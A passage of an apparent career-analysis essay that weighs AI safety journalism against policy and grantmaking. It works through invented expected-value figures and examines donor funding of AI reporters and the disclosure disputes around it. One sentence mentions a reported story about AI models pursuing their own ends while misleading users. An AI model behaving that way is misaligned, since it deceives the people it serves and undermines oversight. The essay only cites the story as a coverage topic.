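80,000 Hours rates AI safety grantmaking above journalism as a career. Its review, *Grantmaking for AI safety*, discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the reviewer's former employer. The review also lists journalism as a useful background for grantmakers, since reporters get to know the field and the people in it, so a few years of reporting need not rule out grantmaking later.

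Some political advocates have a similar complaint. They estimate that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate and think it should be the reverse, because good proposals already exist but nobody is drafting them as bills or pressing legislators to pass them. A reporter can't do that job and stay independent. 80,000 Hours calls advocacy "often neglected", training and recruiting people for AI safety "badly neglected", and research on humanity's long-run strategy "very neglected", with probably only dozens of people doing it full-time. If almost every job in the field is neglected, that can't be the reason to prefer journalism.

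### A worked comparison

A rough way to compare two careers is to multiply, for each, the chance of getting the post, the improvement over whoever would otherwise get it, and the value of the work. The figures below are invented, except that the values of the work keep the survey's ratio of 1.7 to 1 in favour of journalism.

| Post | Chance of getting it | Improvement over next candidate | Value of the work | Expected gain |
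|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 5% | 20% | 170 | 1.7 |
| Policy specialist | 10% | 20% | 100 | 2.0 |

Policy comes out ahead in this example, even though a reporter's work is worth far more. A small change would reverse the result: if the chance of getting the reporting job rises from 5% to 6%, journalism comes out slightly ahead. A candidate with a good portfolio of published stories might have a 15% chance, which raises the journalism figure to 5.1. Experience as a legislative aide could raise the policy figure just as easily.

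However, the chance of getting a post matters mainly before a person applies. Applying for both jobs takes a few weeks' work, and someone who gets both offers can then ignore those chances. Reporting is then worth 20% of 170, or 34, and policy 20% of 100, or 20, so the same person who should have expected more from policy before applying should now take the reporting job. It would be a mistake to rule out either career on the odds alone unless preparing for it takes years.

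The comparison then depends heavily on how much better the applicant is than the next candidate. With 2,000 applications, the Tarbell Center's first reserve is probably nearly as good as its last fellow. If the improvement is only 10%, the reporter's figure falls to 17 and the policy post is again worth more. If the policy post would otherwise stay empty, as Muehlhauser says happens with grantmakers, the improvement is 100% and the policy figure is 100, against 34 for journalism. An applicant can get some idea of the improvement by asking each employer how close the runner-up was and whether they would otherwise have hired nobody. The value of the work is much harder to find out, and that estimate could be wrong by more than any of the other figures.

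### If there is little time

A fellow who applied in November 2026 will start reporting in September 2027 and finish the placement in May 2028. According to 80,000 Hours, some leading AI researchers see a 60% chance that AI will begin automating AI research by the end of 2028. If they are right, the events that most need good reporting may happen while the fellow is still writing stories an editor assigns.

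Suppose a reporter's work is worth 170 a year and a policy specialist's 100 once each is up to speed, and a quarter of that before then. If the reporter takes four years to get up to speed and the policy specialist takes one, the reporter produces 1,190 over ten years and the specialist 925. Over three years, the reporter produces only about 128 and the specialist 225. Which of them produces more depends here on the time period, since neither person's ability nor the value of the work has changed.

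This result depends on policy being quick to enter, which it isn't for someone who needs a degree and a junior post first. It also matters much less to people who can already report. Within months of switching to AI, a technology correspondent has the sources and standing to choose stories. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage, and that not everyone needs to plan around the shortest forecast. A graduate might reasonably plan for a world in which progress stalls and there is time to become a good reporter. For anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years, the senior fellowship is a much better choice than the ordinary one.

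## Can reporters paid by donors worried about AI be independent and trusted?

The most obvious way for a newcomer to enter AI journalism is a fellowship funded mostly by people who worry about AI. This funding could be a serious problem for the career argument. Reporting influences officials and voters because they believe it, and Bernath's claim that newspapers establish shared facts assumes that even hostile readers accept them. If a company can answer a damaging story by pointing out who paid the reporter, the story becomes less convincing. Trust in the media had already fallen to a record low of 28% in a 2025 Gallup poll cited by the Columbia Journalism Review.

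### Where the money comes from

A public database of AI safety grants lists $25,993,457 given to the Tarbell Center since 2022. About 89% came from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another 8% came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, gave $150,000, less than 1% of the total. The database lists the Center under "AI governance, policy, and advocacy", which its staff would dispute.

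In October 2026 the Center announced that it would give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Roush reports that the first grants were $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video show that Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make with NPR. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that the Center had committed about $400,000 over the previous four years, in grants of $1,000 to $20,000. It now plans to offer between $50,000 and $500,000 at a time, and perhaps several million for a few projects. A freelancer can usually manage without a second $5,000 grant, but a newsroom that has used $500,000 to hire a team will find it harder to upset the people who might renew the grant.

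### The NBC News story

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had been using legal demands against nonprofits that criticised it. Futurism reported that at least seven had received subpoenas in the lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk. Tyler Johnston, who founded one of the groups, said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee and every congressional office the group had spoken to. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied similar allegations of intimidation and said the subpoenas were a normal part of the Musk case.

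A Tarbell fellow wrote the NBC story, and OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. It pointed out that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups mentioned in the story, was also one of the Tarbell Center's donors. NBC then quietly added a note disclosing the connection. Tani (2025) revealed the complaint that December in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, on the news site Semafor.

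Nothing in this episode suggests that the donation influenced the story. Any newsroom would want to report that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars was sending subpoenas to its critics, and OpenAI does not seem to have disputed the facts. But the original article should have disclosed the connection, which would have taken one sentence. Because the disclosure came only after OpenAI complained, the funding became a separate story.

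### What the fellows write about

In November 2025, the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It had reviewed articles by the Center's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It argued that donors sceptical of AI were paying to put reporters into major newsrooms, and that these reporters amplified the donors' concerns.

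The review doesn't give the number of articles it covered or the number on each topic, and it doesn't compare the fellows with anyone else. Suppose 60 of every 100 stories by fellows are about risks or regulation. If other AI reporters at the same outlets write 58, the fellowship has hardly changed the coverage, but if they write 30, it may have changed it a lot. A fair comparison would use reporters on the same desks in the same months, because fellows at Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times get very different assignments. Even a large gap would not prove bias, since the Center openly wants more coverage of subjects it thinks newsrooms neglect.

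The review's examples also fit its argument poorly. They include deepfakes, cheating, bigoted models, data centres' energy use and chatbots that may encourage eating disorders, all of which any technology desk would cover. Only one example, about models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is clearly about losing control of AI. The Examiner also notes that negative headlines attract more readers, which would explain gloomy coverage even without donor influence.

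Its argument about money is better. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a fellow whose salary someone else paid. When newsrooms are shrinking, a donor who pays for one kind of reporter changes the mix of stories without editing any of them.

Tani accepts that fellows have produced real scoops but advises editors to think twice about taking reporters from an outside organisation with "an ideological point of view" when trust is so low. Semafor had taken a fellow itself, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani's advice is reasonable, but an editor who follows it may end up with one fewer AI reporter. Tani offers no evidence that readers trust a story less when it comes with a clear disclosure, and whether they do probably depends a lot on the reader.

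### Whom the Pulitzer Center means

When the Pulitzer Center, a journalism organization, announced its nine AI fellows in September 2026, it wrote that "Big Tech is capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". It would be wrong to cite this as a verdict on Tarbell fellows, though the mention of extinction will make many people in the field think of the Tarbell Center. The Pulitzer Center named only Big Tech, and Coefficient Giving is not a technology company, although Moskovitz's fortune came from one. OpenAI fits the description better, because it gives grants to newsrooms and its chief executive has warned of extinction.

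The Pulitzer Center is in an awkward position too. Its AI network lists among its funders the Omidyar Network, which owns shares in Anthropic. The Pulitzer Center also has each fellow write an "impact plan" for bringing their findings to communities and policymakers, which is closer to advocacy than anything the Tarbell Center is known to ask of its fellows.

### The Anthropic connection

During 2026 the critics emphasized money more than ideology. Moskovitz, the Tarbell Center's main backer, was an early investor in Anthropic, so a story that hurts OpenAI could in principle make him richer. In August, Briceno (2026) made this link in a Fox News article, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, and said that TIME and The Verge were not telling readers about it. Crozier (2026) returned to the subject the next month in the Washington Examiner, in *Anthropic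 allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

The most awkward case came in November, when the financial site ZeroHedge reported that Jasmine Sun, whom the New York Times had just hired to write about AI for its opinion section, had received $50,000 from an Omidyar Network residency earlier in the year. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), the Omidyar Network bought its Anthropic shares for $1.5 million in 2024, and they were worth over $55 million when the company went public. The summary also reports that on the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Times published Sun's essay about what the company's employees believe, with no mention of the residency.

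Sun had also received money from the Tarbell Center. Crosson replied that the grant had paid for a different article, an August story about data centres, and that the story had disclosed it. The Omidyar Network said its resident journalists had full editorial autonomy. 凤凰网 found no direct evidence that any investor had interfered with the essay. Still, a reader deciding how far to trust an essay about Anthropic that day would have wanted to know about the funding.

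On 9 November the editor of the Center's newsletter, Transformer, publicly called for Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to resign. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that the newsletter is editorially independent of the Center and does not represent its views. That may well be true, but a critic of the fellowship has little reason to distinguish between the two, since they share a publisher and a main funder. Fellows at other outlets may have to answer for opinions they had no part in.

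### Control over stories and the choice of reporters

Crosson's main reply is that two firewalls separate the donors from the Center and the Center from the newsrooms. The Center says it never directs assignments or angles. People at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media (The Verge's parent company) told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Roose, whose co-host Newton had worked with the Center before, says it did not interfere with editorial decisions. Some fellows' stories have been positive about AI, and some have been critical of Anthropic, which is hard to explain if the purpose is to help Anthropic.

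These witnesses mostly have something to gain from the arrangement. But the critics have looked hard and have not produced a case in which the Center or a donor changed a story. The rules are also standard for the industry. Foundations have given $11 billion to nonprofit journalism since 2009, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and the American Press Institute's published guidance is that newsrooms should keep editorial control, refuse funders any review before publication and never accept directed conclusions. Report for America, which also places reporters in newsrooms, has much the same policy. The firewall therefore probably stops donors from controlling stories, as its defenders say.

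Donors can still influence coverage through their choice of whom to fund. Stephen Downes, who blogs about learning and media, points out that the Center has already exercised its influence by the time it picks the fellows. The Center says it selects for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But in its 2025 appeal, it blamed scepticism on unfamiliarity with the research. Selectors who believe this could sincerely mark down a well-read sceptic for lacking understanding. People who are already worried about AI are also more likely to apply.

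Donor funding can also influence which subjects reporters cover. In June 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) listed six areas in which the Center would pay for stories, including frontier AI companies, the military and China, but not copyright or the environment. The Center is evidently flexible, since it paid for the data centre story that summer, but a freelancer who needs money will naturally pitch what is on the list.

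Bernath partly answers this concern by arguing that placing only like-minded reporters would be manipulation. He adds that getting caught would damage the cause of reducing extinction risk, so the Center also has a selfish reason to avoid this. But he also writes that because it is hard to tell which stories bear on extinction, "we have to fund a lot of reporting about adjacent topics". It sounds as if he would fund less of this reporting if it were easier to tell. This honest admission suggests that the variety in the fellows' work comes partly from what editors will print.

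Influence of this kind is hard to detect because the evidence would be stories that nobody wrote. Coefficient Giving is a fair subject for investigation. Politico reported in 2023 that a group Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" was funding fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. A Tarbell fellow is free to pitch a story like that but may prefer not to, especially if they hope the Center will pay for a second year. If fellows regularly published tough reporting on Coefficient Giving, that would be better evidence of independence than any written policy.

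### OpenAI's money in newsrooms

Companies on the other side of the argument also fund journalism. OpenAI is giving another $10 million to the Lenfest Institute's newsroom fellowships, half in cash and half in product credits (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The Tarbell Center's new programme is also worth $10 million, which may make the two look like rivals.

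Lenfest and the Tarbell Center pay for different things. Lenfest places AI engineers in newsrooms for two years to build tools, such as a chatbot that searches the Philadelphia Inquirer's archives. It does not pay anyone to report on AI companies, so OpenAI has no say in who covers OpenAI, whereas the Tarbell Center does help decide who covers AI. But these newsrooms may need to investigate OpenAI, and they are getting used to its help. The Inquirer's technology chief said he would much rather use the credits than pay for the work himself. That gives publishers a reason to go easy on OpenAI, though probably a weak one for a reporter who doesn't deal with those costs.

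### What a reporter with strong views can do

A reporter who thinks AI might kill everyone can and should be open about it with an editor. Before the first story, the editor should have a written list of the reporter's fellowships, grants, donations and past employers in the field. The problem at NBC was a donor to the organisation that paid the reporter, a link that is easy to miss. The Tarbell Center discloses everyone who gives it more than $10,000, so a fellow can check each draft for those names in a couple of minutes. After the Sun case, it also seems wise to keep mentioning old grants for at least a year when writing about a company in which the funder owns shares.

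Fellows can't make a newsroom print a disclosure, and the Center only asks its partners to do so. Making disclosure a condition of every placement would remove the basis for many of the critics' strongest objections, and the Center would lose almost nothing by it. Until then, an applicant can ask at the interview what the outlet tells its readers about the funding. Poynter (2024) recommends the terms of an environmental reporting fund supported by the Walton Family Foundation. The fund told the public that donors had "no right of review and no influence on story plans".

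Transformer's conflict-of-interest rules are a sensible minimum. Staff can't own shares in companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company. But the rules exempt friendships, which is a large gap in a field this small. A reporter who came from AI safety may have former housemates at Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, and should hand stories about close friends' employers to a colleague. Asking a colleague who thinks the risks are overblown to read a draft also helps, because they will notice loaded words that the reporter's circle takes for granted.

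The safest employer is one that pays the reporter from its ordinary revenue. Experienced reporters can often wait for such a job, but a beginner may have to choose between a donor-funded post and no post at all. Jobs paid from ordinary revenue can still involve conflicts of interest. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that The Atlantic, Vox Media, the Associated Press and News Corp have all licensed content to AI companies, and the New York Times has a deal with Amazon. Applicants should ask about those contracts too, and whether the outlet has ever run a story that embarrassed one of the companies paying it.
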